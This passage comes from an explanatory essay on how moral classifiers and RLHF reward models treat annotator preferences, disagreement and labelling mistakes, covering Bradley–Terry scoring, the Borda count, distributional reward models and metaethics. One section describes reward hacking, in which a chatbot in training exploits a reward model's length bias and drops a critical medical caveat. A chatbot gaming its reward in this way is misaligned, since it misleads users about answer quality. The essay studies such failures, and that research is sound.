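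| Meaning of one output | 0.75 for "bad" is a 75% chance that an annotator would use that label | 3.1 has no meaning by itself |
| Meaning of a difference | A difference in how likely the label is | 1.1 is a 75% chance that an annotator would prefer the higher-scoring answer |
| Effect of adding a constant before the logistic function | The prediction changes | Nothing changes if both answers get the same constant |
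| Two bad items | Identifies both as bad | Shows which one people would choose |
| How bad an item is | Not measured | Not measured |

The score has no zero point because annotators only compare responses, but a network with a single numerical output can still learn verdicts. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) turned labelled scenarios, including some from ETHICS, into comparisons. They attached the correct label to one copy of a text and the incorrect label to another, then trained the model to score the first copy higher. The difference between the scores for "this action, good" and "this action, bad" is then a verdict on the action. They chose this format so that they could use one design for every task, but noted that predicting "correct" or "incorrect" directly would be more natural for such data.

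### What the formula assumes about people

The Bradley–Terry model simplifies human choice in several ways:

- One number is enough. A reply may be honest but unkind, or harmless but useless, and the score has to trade these qualities off against each other.
- Preferences are transitive: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The formula even fixes the percentages. If 75% prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, then 90% must prefer A to C.
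- Every annotator has the same scores. A 75% preference for A looks the same whether all annotators lean mildly towards it or three quarters of them are certain and the rest equally certain of the opposite.
- The alternative makes no difference to an answer's score. In reality, a blunt reply may seem considerate next to an insulting one and harsh next to a gentle one.
- One answer always wins. The basic formula has no outcome for "equally good" or "equally bad".

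Raheja and Pochhi explain how transitivity fails. People may judge each pair by a different quality, so their preferences can form a circle. They might prefer a frank reply to a kind one for its honesty, the kind one to a brief one for its warmth, and the brief one to the frank one because it doesn't lecture. If 75% of annotators hold each of these preferences, the formula fits them best by giving all three replies the same score. It then predicts a 50% chance for every pair, instead of 75% for the reply people preferred.

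Annotators can often record how strongly they prefer an answer, but Lambert reports that most developers reduce this to a simple choice. For Llama 2, Meta instead subtracted a margin from the score difference inside the loss, so that a strong preference called for a larger gap. In Lambert's illustration, answers rated 5 and 2 have a margin of 3. With our scores of 3.1 and 2.0, this raises the loss from 0.29 to 2.04 and pushes the scores further apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing benefits. A margin wouldn't supply a zero point either, since answers rated 4 and 1 have the same margin as answers rated 5 and 2.

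Lambert still calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well, and a model can predict most choices correctly even if some preferences are circular. The assumptions matter more when someone treats the score as a full account of what people value.

### How training uses the score

The reinforcement learning step of RLHF, with its penalty for straying from the starting model, aims to maximise

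average r(x, y) − β × KL

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. For a fixed prompt, the ideal result has a simple form:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose only two answers are possible and the starting model is equally likely to give either. With scores of 3.1 and 2.0 and β at 1, the trained chatbot gives the first answer 75% of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds rise to about 60,000 to 1, so the chatbot almost always gives an answer that annotators only mildly preferred.

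Adding a constant to both scores doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies both quantities in the formula by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are made to add up to 1. The scores therefore have no fixed zero point. Developers can still use them to train a chatbot, because training requires only knowing which answers to make more likely at the expense of others. The missing zero is a problem when a program has to decide whether any of the available answers is good enough.

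The score is most reliable for answers similar to those that annotators compared. Zhao describes a medical question where the annotator prefers a cautious answer to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. If careful answers in the data also tend to be longer, a reward model that scores answers by their length will predict the annotators' choices almost as well as one that scores them by their care. New comparisons of the same kind would hardly expose the mistake. But a chatbot in training can write a long answer without the caveat, and if the reward model gives that answer a high score, the next adjustment to the chatbot makes such answers more common.

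*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces this kind of failure to compression. The reward signal captures only some of the many dimensions of people's aims, and a flexible model under strong optimisation finds answers that exploit what the signal leaves out. The KL penalty limits the damage but doesn't distinguish real improvements from exploited errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, with enough optimisation, the score can keep rising while people's actual satisfaction levels off or falls.

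Errors also matter when a program generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, even if all of them are bad. Rho and Lee tested this on film reviews, using an automatic sentiment model in place of human annotators. Their reward model was trained on choices that included rejecting both answers, so its scores had a zero point. As the number of candidates per prompt grew from 1 to 32, the average quality of the selected answers rose, but the number of unacceptable answers that the model passed as acceptable also rose, from 104 to 210 out of 1,000 prompts. More candidates make it more likely that one will score far above its real quality. The experiment was small and simulated, but this mechanism does not depend on film reviews.

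### Reward models with richer outputs

Lambert writes in the November 2026 version of the textbook that most preference tuning still uses Bradley–Terry models. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026), for example, uses the loss derived above to train models that score a tutor's replies to pupils' mistakes.

Some reward models for reasoning tasks learn from labels on single items, much as Delphi does, rather than from comparisons. An outcome reward model learns from answers labelled right or wrong and estimates the probability that an answer is correct. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, often as −1 (incorrect), 0 (neutral) or 1 (correct). Lambert notes that training on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer still produces an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, so its score isn't a probability of correctness.

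*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. The chance of preferring A to B is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. Suppose A is equally likely to be a 4 or an 8, while B is certainly a 6. The chance of preferring A is 50%, but the spread in A's ratings shows an uncertainty that a single score would hide. The paper reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models. A fixed scale doesn't by itself settle which ratings are acceptable, so the researchers also used labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to tie parts of the scale to levels of quality.

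Generative reward models write a critique of both answers before choosing one, which could supply the reason that a bare score leaves out. It is less clear whether they choose better. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as more accurate than models that output only a score, while Lambert says they tend to do worse on tests of reward models. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* lists close results for two DeepSeek models of the same size. Averaged over four benchmarks, the one that writes critiques scored 69.9 and the Bradley–Terry one scored 68.6.

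The written reasons are not always sound. Wang and colleagues found that 20–30% of correct choices typically came with a flawed critique. The figure was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one case, a model comparing two accounts of the causes of the French Revolution chose the same one as the human annotator. The annotator had rejected the other for historical errors, but the model called both factually correct and praised its choice for being better structured. With only two options, a model can easily make the right choice for the wrong reason. Wang and colleagues improved the critiques by also rewarding the model for raising the same main points as a human critic. They identified flawed critiques through the same comparison with human ones, so their figures may include sound reasons that the human critic didn't mention.

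## What happens to disagreement among annotators in each model?

When annotators label the same case differently, researchers can discard the case, keep only the most common label (the majority label), or record the share of annotators who chose each label (a soft label). The datasets behind Delphi include examples of all three. Reward models often learn from a single annotator's choice between each pair of responses, which doesn't show how other annotators would have chosen.

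### Verdicts with the disagreement removed

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted ETHICS to contain only clear-cut cases. After a worker wrote a scenario, several others relabelled it, and the researchers discarded it if agreement was low. The longer scenarios came from a Reddit forum whose users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The researchers kept a post only if it had at least 100 votes and at least 95% of voters agreed. This filtering makes the labels dependable, but it also removes cases that divide people from the model's training data.

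Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether such models were less confident about divisive cases than about clear-cut ones, using about 1,000 long scenarios on which Reddit users had split. The models' confidence was a poor guide to disagreement among people. Given one scenario of each kind, RoBERTa-large, the best of the three language models tested, was less confident about the divisive one 69% of the time. The figures for the other two were 58% and 56%, and guessing would give 50%.

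Agreement among annotators also depends on who they are. The writers and labellers came from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. When annotators in India judged the commonsense scenarios, their answers matched the labels 93.9% of the time.

The Norm Bank inherited its source collections' handling of disagreement among annotators. The Delphi team had no direct access to the original annotators, and the largest source, Social Chemistry, recorded little disagreement. According to Jiang and colleagues, Social Chemistry has 292,000 rules of thumb and 365,000 sets of labels for them. If every rule has at least one set, at least three quarters of the rules have only one. The labels on such a rule show what one person thought, but not whether others would have agreed.

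An annotator who chooses the "discretionary" class is judging that the action is up to the person, not that the case is disputed. Everyone could agree that wearing a white shirt to a funeral is discretionary. Some people would call mercy killing "bad" and others "good", and perhaps few on either side would call it discretionary. If someone coded the classes as −1, 0 and 1 and averaged the answers, an even split between "bad" and "good" would give 0, the same as a unanimous "discretionary".

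The Delphi team also used majority labels when three workers assessed each of Delphi's answers, so two votes for "plausible" counted as much as three. This can make a model's answers look more widely accepted than they are. If each worker independently had an 80% chance of accepting an answer, the majority would accept it about 90% of the time. The published 92.8% is the share of answers that at least two of the three workers accepted, and an individual reader might well accept fewer.

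Jiang and colleagues built an improved model, Delphi+, for which they asked at least three annotators about each of 78,131 queries from Delphi's public website. They got about 200,000 question–answer pairs, or more than two per query, which suggests that they kept individual answers instead of reducing each query to one label. Training on conflicting answers to the same question works much like training on a soft label. If 60% of the answers are "bad", the loss is lowest when the model gives "bad" a probability of 60%.

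### Keeping the votes

SCRUPLES (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021), the collection from which the Norm Bank took its pairs of actions, kept all the votes. It contains 32,766 anecdotes from the forum "Am I the Asshole?" and 626,714 judgements by forum members. Each judgement blames the anecdote's author, the other person, everybody or nobody, or asks for more information. Half the anecdotes have at least eight judgements. In one anecdote, the author had told a salesperson "Sorry, not interested" and shut the door. A friend thought this was rude, but all seven forum members whose votes the dataset records blamed the salesperson.

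The collection also includes 10,000 pairs of actions. Five crowdworkers voted on which action in each pair was less ethical, and the dataset again gives the vote count. When the Delphi team added these pairs to the Norm Bank, it reduced each count to a single choice, so a 5–0 vote and a 3–2 vote became the same label.

Lourie and colleagues wanted a model to predict the whole distribution of votes. An ordinary classifier gives each class one probability. A probability of 50% for "the author is wrong" can mean either that half the community holds that view or that everyone agrees but the classifier can't predict which verdict they share.

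To separate the two, they changed the last layer of the network. It produces a positive number α for each class instead of a probability. If A is the sum of these numbers, the predicted share of votes for a class is α/A. The size of A shows how firmly the model holds to that prediction, because each vote on a case changes the predicted chance for the next one:

P(next vote is for this class) = (α + k) / (A + n)

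Here n is the number of votes so far and k is the number for this class. With two classes, compare a model that gives both an α of 0.1 with a model that gives both an α of 50:

| | Both α = 0.1 | Both α = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first vote is "wrong" | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the second vote is the same as the first | 92% | 50.5% |
| Chance that ten votes are unanimous | 77% | 0.3% |

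The first model predicts that most people will agree, but gives each verdict an equal chance of being the majority view. The second predicts an almost even split. Both predictions come from a Dirichlet-multinomial distribution. Training multiplies the predicted chances of the successive votes and minimises the negative logarithm of the product, which makes the recorded votes as probable as possible. A single vote per case could not distinguish the two models, since both give the first vote a 50% chance.

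### The highest score a model could reach

If people split 60 to 40 over a case, no model can predict every individual's answer. Even a model that predicts the majority view can be marked wrong, because the label comes from a small sample. With five annotators from this population, the minority view will win the vote about 32% of the time. A model therefore cannot score 100% on divisive cases, and it would be useful to know the highest possible score.

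Lourie and colleagues call their estimate of this limit BEST (Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus). It is the expected score of an imaginary model that knows the true share of people behind each answer but not which annotators happened to take part. They compute it in three steps:

1. They fit a Dirichlet distribution to the vote counts for the whole test set. It describes how the true shares vary from case to case.
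2. For each case, they combine this distribution with the votes for that case, which gives a range of plausible true shares. A 5–0 vote makes near-unanimity likely without proving it.
3. They average the score that the imaginary model would get over these plausible shares.

In simulations with a known right answer, the accuracy estimate was off by 0.1% on data resembling the anecdotes and by 1.1% with only three annotators per case.

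The table gives their test results for RoBERTa. F1 measures how well a model predicts the majority label. Cross-entropy measures how well its probabilities fit the full set of votes, and lower values are better.

| | Anecdotes: F1 | Anecdotes: cross-entropy | Pairs: F1 | Pairs: cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.305 | 1.046 | 0.746 | 0.577 |
| Trained on full counts, with the new layer | 0.302 | 1.030 | 0.783 | 0.566 |
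| People | 0.490 | – | 0.804 | – |
| BEST estimate | 0.707 | 0.742 | 0.846 | 0.498 |

The full counts improved the cross-entropy slightly on both tasks, closing about 5% of the gap between the majority-label model and the estimated limit for anecdotes and about 14% for pairs. Lourie and colleagues think that much of the remaining difficulty with the anecdotes comes from understanding long, complicated stories.

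They also compared the new layer with simple soft labels on the development data. RoBERTa's cross-entropy on the anecdotes was 1.043 with majority labels and 1.027 with either soft labels or the new layer. On pairs it was 0.578 with majority labels and 0.570 with either of the other two. The improvement therefore seems to come from keeping the votes and not from the Dirichlet-multinomial formula. The formula adds the ability to tell a divided public from an uncertain model. Treating every vote as a separate example worked less well on the anecdotes (1.045), probably because some of them had thousands more votes than others and dominated the training.

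BEST also helps explain one of Delphi's weaker results, on test pairs taken from SCRUPLES, where Delphi chose the more acceptable action 77.9% of the time. The estimated limit for such pairs is an F1 of 0.846, which should be close to the limit for accuracy because the two possible answers are almost equally common. Perhaps two thirds of Delphi's errors on this task were therefore unavoidable. The same calculation requires several annotators per case, which most of the Norm Bank lacks, so we don't know how much of Delphi's 20.4% error on three classes comes from the model and how much from disagreement among people.

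### How often annotators agree about pairs

For InstructGPT, OpenAI had a single annotator label most of the comparisons to save money. The 72.6% agreement it measured between annotators could arise in very different ways. Annotators could split 84 to 16 on every pair, in which case a single label usually matches the majority. They could also be unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, in which case a single label is uninformative for more than half the pairs.

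In Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data from 2022, annotators chose the more helpful answer in one half and the more harmless one in the other, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) point out in *Distributional Preference Learning*. A reward model trained on both halves doesn't receive the annotators' instructions as an input. If one annotator preferred an answer explaining in detail how to pick a lock and another preferred a refusal, they would appear to disagree, although they may have answered different questions.

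Later datasets have more annotators per pair. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual annotations for two of these datasets, whose makers had previously released only combined annotations. They counted preferences as diverging if annotators favoured different answers, excluding pairs where all the preferences were slight or tied.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
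|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers | About 10,000 | About 12,000 |
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Task | Compare the two answers, with ties allowed | Rate each answer from 1 to 5 |
| Pairs with diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs where each answer had a strong supporter | 11% | 15% |
| Agreement (weighted kappa; 0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.268 | 0.389 |

The original HelpSteer2 release excluded about 2,000 pairs with high annotator disagreement, much as Hendrycks and colleagues excluded high-disagreement moral scenarios. Zhang and colleagues added the HelpSteer2 pairs back.

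Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the disputed pairs to find out why annotators disagreed. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and unclear prompts in about a fifth of each. Errors in the answers, which annotators may have missed or weighed differently, came up in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement reflects annotators' tastes rather than their mistakes. The samples were small, and three of the researchers who labelled the same examples agreed only moderately on the causes (kappa of about 0.6), so the percentages are rough.

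Some of the disagreement had moral content. In 20% of the MultiPref sample, annotators disagreed about two ways of refusing a request, for example over whether to challenge a prejudice in the question. The HelpSteer2 sample contained no disagreements of this kind. The amount of moral disagreement in a dataset depends heavily on what its prompts are about.

Annotators tend to agree more when they compare items than when they score them. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had annotators judge aesthetic quality in both ways. The correlation between an annotator's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 with scores. Some annotators were much harsher than others, with average scores ranging from 2.30 to 3.65. Comparisons remove these differences in harshness, which is useful if the aim is to rank images or texts. With moral judgements, however,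 the differences removed can be the disagreement that matters. Two people may agree that lying to a friend is worse than ignoring a call, while only one of them thinks ignoring the call is wrong.

### How a reward model can overrule a majority

Suppose annotators rank three replies to the person who ignored a friend's call. Reply A says there is nothing to apologise for, B suggests ringing back in the evening, and C calls the behaviour rude and recommends an apology. Of the annotators, 60% see no harm in ignoring the call and rank the replies A, B, C. The other 40% think the friend deserves a response and rank them B, C, A.

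Most annotators prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives B the highest score. With C set at 0, A scores about 1.24 and B about 1.55.

| Pair | What annotators choose | What the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% choose A | 42% choose A |
| A or C | 60% choose A | 78% choose A |
| B or C | 100% choose B | 82% choose B |

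Training corrects the reward model's scores more after an unexpected choice, and a reply's score settles when the corrections from its wins and losses cancel out. At that point, the reply's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual one. B ranks first because it wins 70% of its comparisons, while A wins 60% and C wins 20%. The model can't match the win rate in each of the three pairs because it has only one score per reply.

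Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this happens in general. A Bradley–Terry fit ranks the answers by how often they win on average, provided that every pair of answers appears equally often, the data are unlimited, and the model can give any answer any score. This is the order given by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot. With two points for first place and one for second, A averages 1.2 points, B 1.4 and C 0.4. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimization, which doesn't use a separate reward model, also follows the Borda count.

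B may well be the better choice. Nobody ranks it last, while 40% of annotators rank A last, and many people would accept a compromise over the favourite of a narrow majority. But the result depends on C, which every annotator ranks below B. Without C, A would win by 60 to 40. Whether a reward model scores A or B higher can therefore depend on which other replies the chatbot produced when the developers collected comparisons.

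The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misstate their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's win rate would fall to 40% and their favourite, A, would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues regard this as a weakness of RLHF. It is probably minor when paid annotators know little about how others will choose, and more serious when members of the public can organise to influence a chatbot.

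An average win rate also leaves out how much each choice matters to people. If we could measure the benefit of each reply on a common scale, the 60% majority might gain 10 from A, 1 from B and nothing from C, while the 40% minority gains 2 from B, 1 from C and nothing from A. The average benefit is then 6 for A and 1.4 for B. If A is worth only 2 to the majority and B is worth 10 to the minority, the averages become 1.2 for A and 4.6 for B. Both cases produce the same comparisons because everyone's ranking stays the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can determine from such comparisons which reply does more good on average.

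"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" gives the example of a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Training on these users' comparisons would make the chatbot mention the grants less often. This would be slightly more convenient for most users but would seriously harm those who need the money. Giving more weight to intense preferences also has risks, because it would give more influence to whoever holds the most extreme views.

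### What a 60/40 split can mean

Even for a single pair of answers, the share of annotators who chose each one leaves much about the group undetermined. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out how much. The table shows three groups that would each split 60/40 if annotators had to choose an answer.

| | Chooses A | Same person changes their answer when asked again | Would choose "no preference" if allowed |
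|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers, leaning slightly towards A | 60% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always choose A and 40% always choose B | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always choose A and 80% have no preference | 60% | 40% | 80% |

In the third group, people without a preference pick at random, so half of them choose A. A Bradley–Terry model would learn the same score difference, about 0.4, from all three groups.

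The last two columns show what would distinguish the groups, since two different annotators disagree 48% of the time in every group. If annotators contradict themselves as often as they disagree with each other, the disagreement is due to wavering. If they are much more consistent with themselves than with each other, they have stable differences. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeating questions measures the stable part of the disagreement and that a "no preference" option measures how many people have no real preference. Researchers need both measurements to fully explain the disagreement.

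The right way to handle disagreement depends on why annotators disagree. If they are wavering, averaging their choices makes sense. If two groups hold firm, opposing views, a developer might give different users different answers. If most people have no preference, the chatbot could ask what the user wants. Saravanan and colleagues simulated these three situations. A rule that used only forced choices did little better than guessing at which approach was right, but the choice became reliable when the data also included repeated questions and a "no preference" option.

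The method would be harder to use with real annotators. People remember their earlier answers and may repeat them to seem consistent, which would hide their uncertainty. The method also needs many repeated answers. Under the simulation's conditions, the paper's formula for a guaranteed result requires about 9,000 answers for one pair at 95% confidence. The formula is deliberately conservative, and the simulation needed no more than 64 per pair, but MultiPref has only four annotators for each pair.

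Comparisons of two items also don't show what the camps are. Suppose half the annotators rank three replies A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50/50, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. In the first case, everyone puts B in the middle, so a developer looking for a compromise should choose B. In the second case, the compromise is A. Anonymous comparisons of two replies can't distinguish these cases, but asking people to rank all three would.

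Raheja and Pochhi report that identifying types of annotators from their preferences requires rankings of at least three answers. InstructGPT's annotators provided such rankings, but OpenAI split them into pairs for training and lost the information about which preferences came from the same ranking.

### Reward models with a spread of scores

A reward model can represent disagreement by giving each answer a range of scores. In a method they call distributional preference learning, Siththaranjan and colleagues replaced the single score with a mean and a variance, or with probabilities for a series of possible scores. The spread is meant to represent differences between annotators, or between the instructions they followed, and should remain however much data the model receives.

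In a test on the helpful-and-harmless data, the model was not told which instruction applied to each comparison. When it was trained on only one half of the data, the answers themselves accounted for 89% (helpful) or 77% (harmless) of the variation in scores. When it was trained on both halves together, this fell to 53%. The drop showed that people's choices were also affected by something missing from the model's input.

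The spread can also make a reward model more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and checked how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary model trained on both halves did so 25.1% of the time. The distributional model with a series of possible scores did so 32.1% of the time when the researchers compared average scores, but 13.4% when they compared scores near the bottom of each answer's range. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2% either way, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

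The improvement therefore came from judging each answer by its lowest plausible score, which gives a kind of veto to whoever would object most strongly. This makes sense when someone asks how to build a weapon, but when someone asks whether to apologise to a friend, it would favour bland answers that nobody much dislikes.

Zhang and colleagues trained a similar model on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using ties and how strongly annotators preferred an answer. The model predicts a range for the difference between two scores. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. Suppose two answers have the same average score. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.3, the model predicts that about 90% of annotators will call it a tie. If it is 2, the model predicts that only 20% will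 call it a tie and 45% will have a strong preference, split evenly between the two answers. A Bradley–Terry model would give a score difference of zero in both cases.

In the same study, ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models did no better than guessing at picking out the pairs of responses on which people strongly disagreed. They scored between 0.44 and 0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training them on every annotator's choice instead of the majority label made almost no difference. The distributional model scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and predicted people's choices about as well as the ordinary models did. A model that predicted how many annotators would give each rating from 1 to 5 scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2.

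These scores are better than guessing but too low for a developer to rely on for individual pairs. The extra information from annotators seems to matter, since an earlier version of the distributional model, trained only on which answer won, scored 0.55 and 0.57 and was much worse at predicting people's choices.

Replacing human annotators with a language model doesn't solve the problem either. When Zhang and colleagues used one to judge the MultiPref pairs, it picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs where annotators' preferences diverged and 73.1% of those where they agreed. When annotators disagreed over whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge chose the reply that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A chatbot designed to refuse whenever some people object would therefore get a lower score. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such divisive cases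 from general tests of ability.

### Models of several groups

Another approach is to learn separate preferences for different annotators or groups. If a dataset records who made each choice, a model can take the annotator's identity as an input, which works best when each person has made many choices. With fewer choices per person, researchers can assume a small number of groups and infer which one each annotator belongs to. The procedure starts with a guess about each group's preferences, estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each group, updates the groups' preferences, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), recent extensions of direct preference optimization use this procedure to train a separate version of the chatbot for each group. The paper also discusses collecting richer feedback, such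 as preferences among three answers, because comparisons of two may not reveal the groups.

The number of groups doesn't have to be fixed in advance. *Modeling Preferences* (2023) uses rankings and ratings to estimate it, along with each group's size, its preferences and how closely its members agree. In the paper's example, some reviewers may prefer basic research while others favour research with medical applications. A milder option is to assume that people vary continuously instead of forming separate groups. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes MixDPO, a method that learns how sensitivity to the difference between two answers varies across a population. This allows for people who choose consistently and people who choose almost at random, but it doesn't identify groups with opposite views.

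With all these methods, the developer of a chatbot that serves everyone must still choose a group to follow or a way of combining the groups. Using the Borda count settles this without anyone having discussed it, while modelling several groups at least makes the choice visible. A chatbot that adapts to each user instead needs some evidence of which group the user belongs to. Adapting in this way is unobjectionable when groups differ over the length of answers, but on moral questions people would mostly hear the views of their own side.

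Researchers modelling verdicts can also record the considerations behind them. *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023) covers the values, rights and duties that bear on a situation, and its annotation form let people describe, in their own words, any that were missing. For the ignored phone call, the considerations might include loyalty to a friend and a right to be left alone. Two annotators could accept both and still reach opposite verdicts because they weigh them differently. A list of considerations could show what annotators disagreed about, but it doesn't include the weights, so it can't replace a soft label, which shows how many people gave each verdict.

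## When is an annotation a mistake, and what was done about mistakes?

Anyone would call an annotation a mistake if the annotator pressed the wrong button or skipped a sentence that changes the case. Software can introduce mistakes too. For SCRUPLES, Lourie and colleagues used a program to extract Reddit users' votes from the abbreviations in their comments, and checked 625 of the comments by hand. Among those, every vote the program recorded as "nobody is wrong" was correct, but it missed 14% of the votes of that kind.

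It is harder to say what counts as a mistake when an annotator has read the case carefully and answered sincerely. Suppose nearly everyone labels ignoring a friend's call as rude, but one annotator, after some thought, labels it as good. That annotator may be wrong, or may just feel differently. Whether we call the label a mistake depends partly on what we think a moral label is.

### Beliefs and attitudes

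According to cognitivism, an annotator who labels an action "wrong" is expressing a belief about it. That belief can be false even if the annotator is careful and sincere, and even if a whole group of annotators shares it.

Expressivists hold that a moral statement mainly expresses an attitude, such as approval or disapproval. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer defended an early and blunt version in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He argued that "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only "You stole that money", and that "wrongly" just shows the speaker's disapproval, as a tone of horror would. Someone who doesn't disapprove of stealing can quarrel with the speaker but can't strictly contradict them, because neither has said anything true or false. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson, who held a similar view, called such a quarrel a disagreement in attitude. According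 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, philosophers of this school also thought moral words might serve to stir the same feelings in others.

An attitude can still be careless or ill-informed. Ayer thought that people who seem to argue about values are really arguing about facts. Each tries to show that the other has misjudged someone's motive, the effects of an action or the circumstances. Suppose an annotator excuses the ignored call because they missed a line saying the friend was ringing from a hospital. They would probably change the label once someone pointed this out. But if two annotators agree on all the facts and still feel differently, Ayer would say that they have nothing left to argue about and that neither is mistaken.

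Ayer also noticed that "wrong" can be used to report that a kind of conduct offends the moral sense of a particular society, which is a sociological claim and can be true or false. Delphi's "It's rude" is a claim of this sort if it is taken as a forecast of what annotators would answer. An expressivist can therefore call one of Delphi's forecasts false without thinking that the annotators' own labels are true or false.

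People often talk about morality in ways that Ayer's theory doesn't allow. They say that slavery was wrong even where most people approved of it, and that they themselves could be wrong about eating meat. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out, old-fashioned expressivism has to reject even the sentence "It is true that eating people is wrong". The philosopher Simon Blackburn set out to justify such talk while keeping the expressivist starting point. In the interview *Quasi-realism in moral philosophy*, Blackburn (2002) describes moralising as a practical activity in which people express attitudes and put pressure on one another's plans and conduct. He calls his position quasi-realism because people talk as if there were a moral reality, and he thinks he can explain why they are entitled to.

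Blackburn considered admissions of moral fallibility the hardest kind of sentence for an expressivist to explain. *Fallibility without Facts* (2021) sets out his solution. When someone says that they might be wrong about eating meat, they are allowing that their judgement might be "unstable through improvement", meaning that they might change their mind if, for example, they were better informed or their views fitted together better. An expressivist can therefore call a sincere label mistaken if the annotator would give it up after improving their view of the case.

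Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, accepts that this explains much of what people mean by moral error, but argues that it fails for fundamental errors, which no such improvement would remove. If a person's error is always a judgement that improvement would undo, a judgement that would survive every improvement can't be an error. Under quasi-realism, each of us must therefore conclude that we ourselves can't be fundamentally wrong, although other people can. Derek Parfit and Thomas Scanlon have endorsed versions of this objection, and Blackburn has replied to it.

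### Either model can go with either reading

A moral classifier can predict the attitudes people express, and people can rank things correctly or incorrectly. The difference between moral classifiers and reward models is therefore not the difference between beliefs and attitudes, even though "It's wrong" sounds like a statement of fact and "I prefer this one" sounds like a matter of taste.

ETHICS contains both kinds of data, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe them in almost the opposite way. They call their yes-or-no moral scenarios a difficult form of sentiment prediction, in which the model predicts whether someone would react positively or negatively to an act. That sounds like predicting attitudes, though elsewhere they describe the same task as a test of knowledge about what should be.

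For another part of the collection, workers wrote pairs of scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person involved. In one pair, someone either bites into an apple that turns out to be sour or eats a laundry detergent pod. Workers had to answer from the perspective of a typical American, whatever their own tastes. Other workers then ranked the scenarios again, and the researchers threw out those with substantial disagreement. They tested whether models reproduced what the paper calls "the true ordering". The researchers trained the models with the same loss that reward models use, but they treated the rankings as something an annotator could get wrong.

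In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Condorcet treated votes as evidence of a correct order. He assumed that one option really is better and that each voter is more likely than not to recognise it. In 1988 the economist Peyton Young interpreted this as a statistical method. The method calculates how probable the actual votes would be if each possible ranking were the true one, and picks the ranking that makes them most probable. If every voter has the same chance of being right about every pair, this is the ranking that agrees with the largest number of individual choices.

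We can try this on the three replies about the ignored call, which 60% of annotators ranked A, B, C and 40% ranked B, C, A. With 100 annotators, there are 300 choices between pairs. The order A, B, C agrees with 220 of them and the order B, A, C with 200, so Condorcet's method puts A first. The Bradley–Terry fit put B first. Both methods can treat the choices as noisy evidence of a hidden order, but Condorcet's method, on Young's reading, assumes mistakes are equally likely for every pair, while the Bradley–Terry model assumes they become rarer as the gap between two replies grows. We can't tell from the choices alone whether the 40% misjudged A or just liked B better.

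The loss function doesn't settle this either. When a reward model predicts a 75% chance that an annotator will choose A, this can mean that annotators recognise the better reply three times out of four, or that three quarters of them prefer A. Training is the same in both cases. How the builders dealt with answers that seemed wrong helps show what they assumed.

### Mistakes in verdicts

Lourie and colleagues used MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) to vet the crowdworkers who compared pairs of actions for SCRUPLES. MACE scores each worker's reliability by how well their answers agree with other workers'. It assumes that every item has a correct label and that an unreliable worker sometimes guesses instead of giving it.

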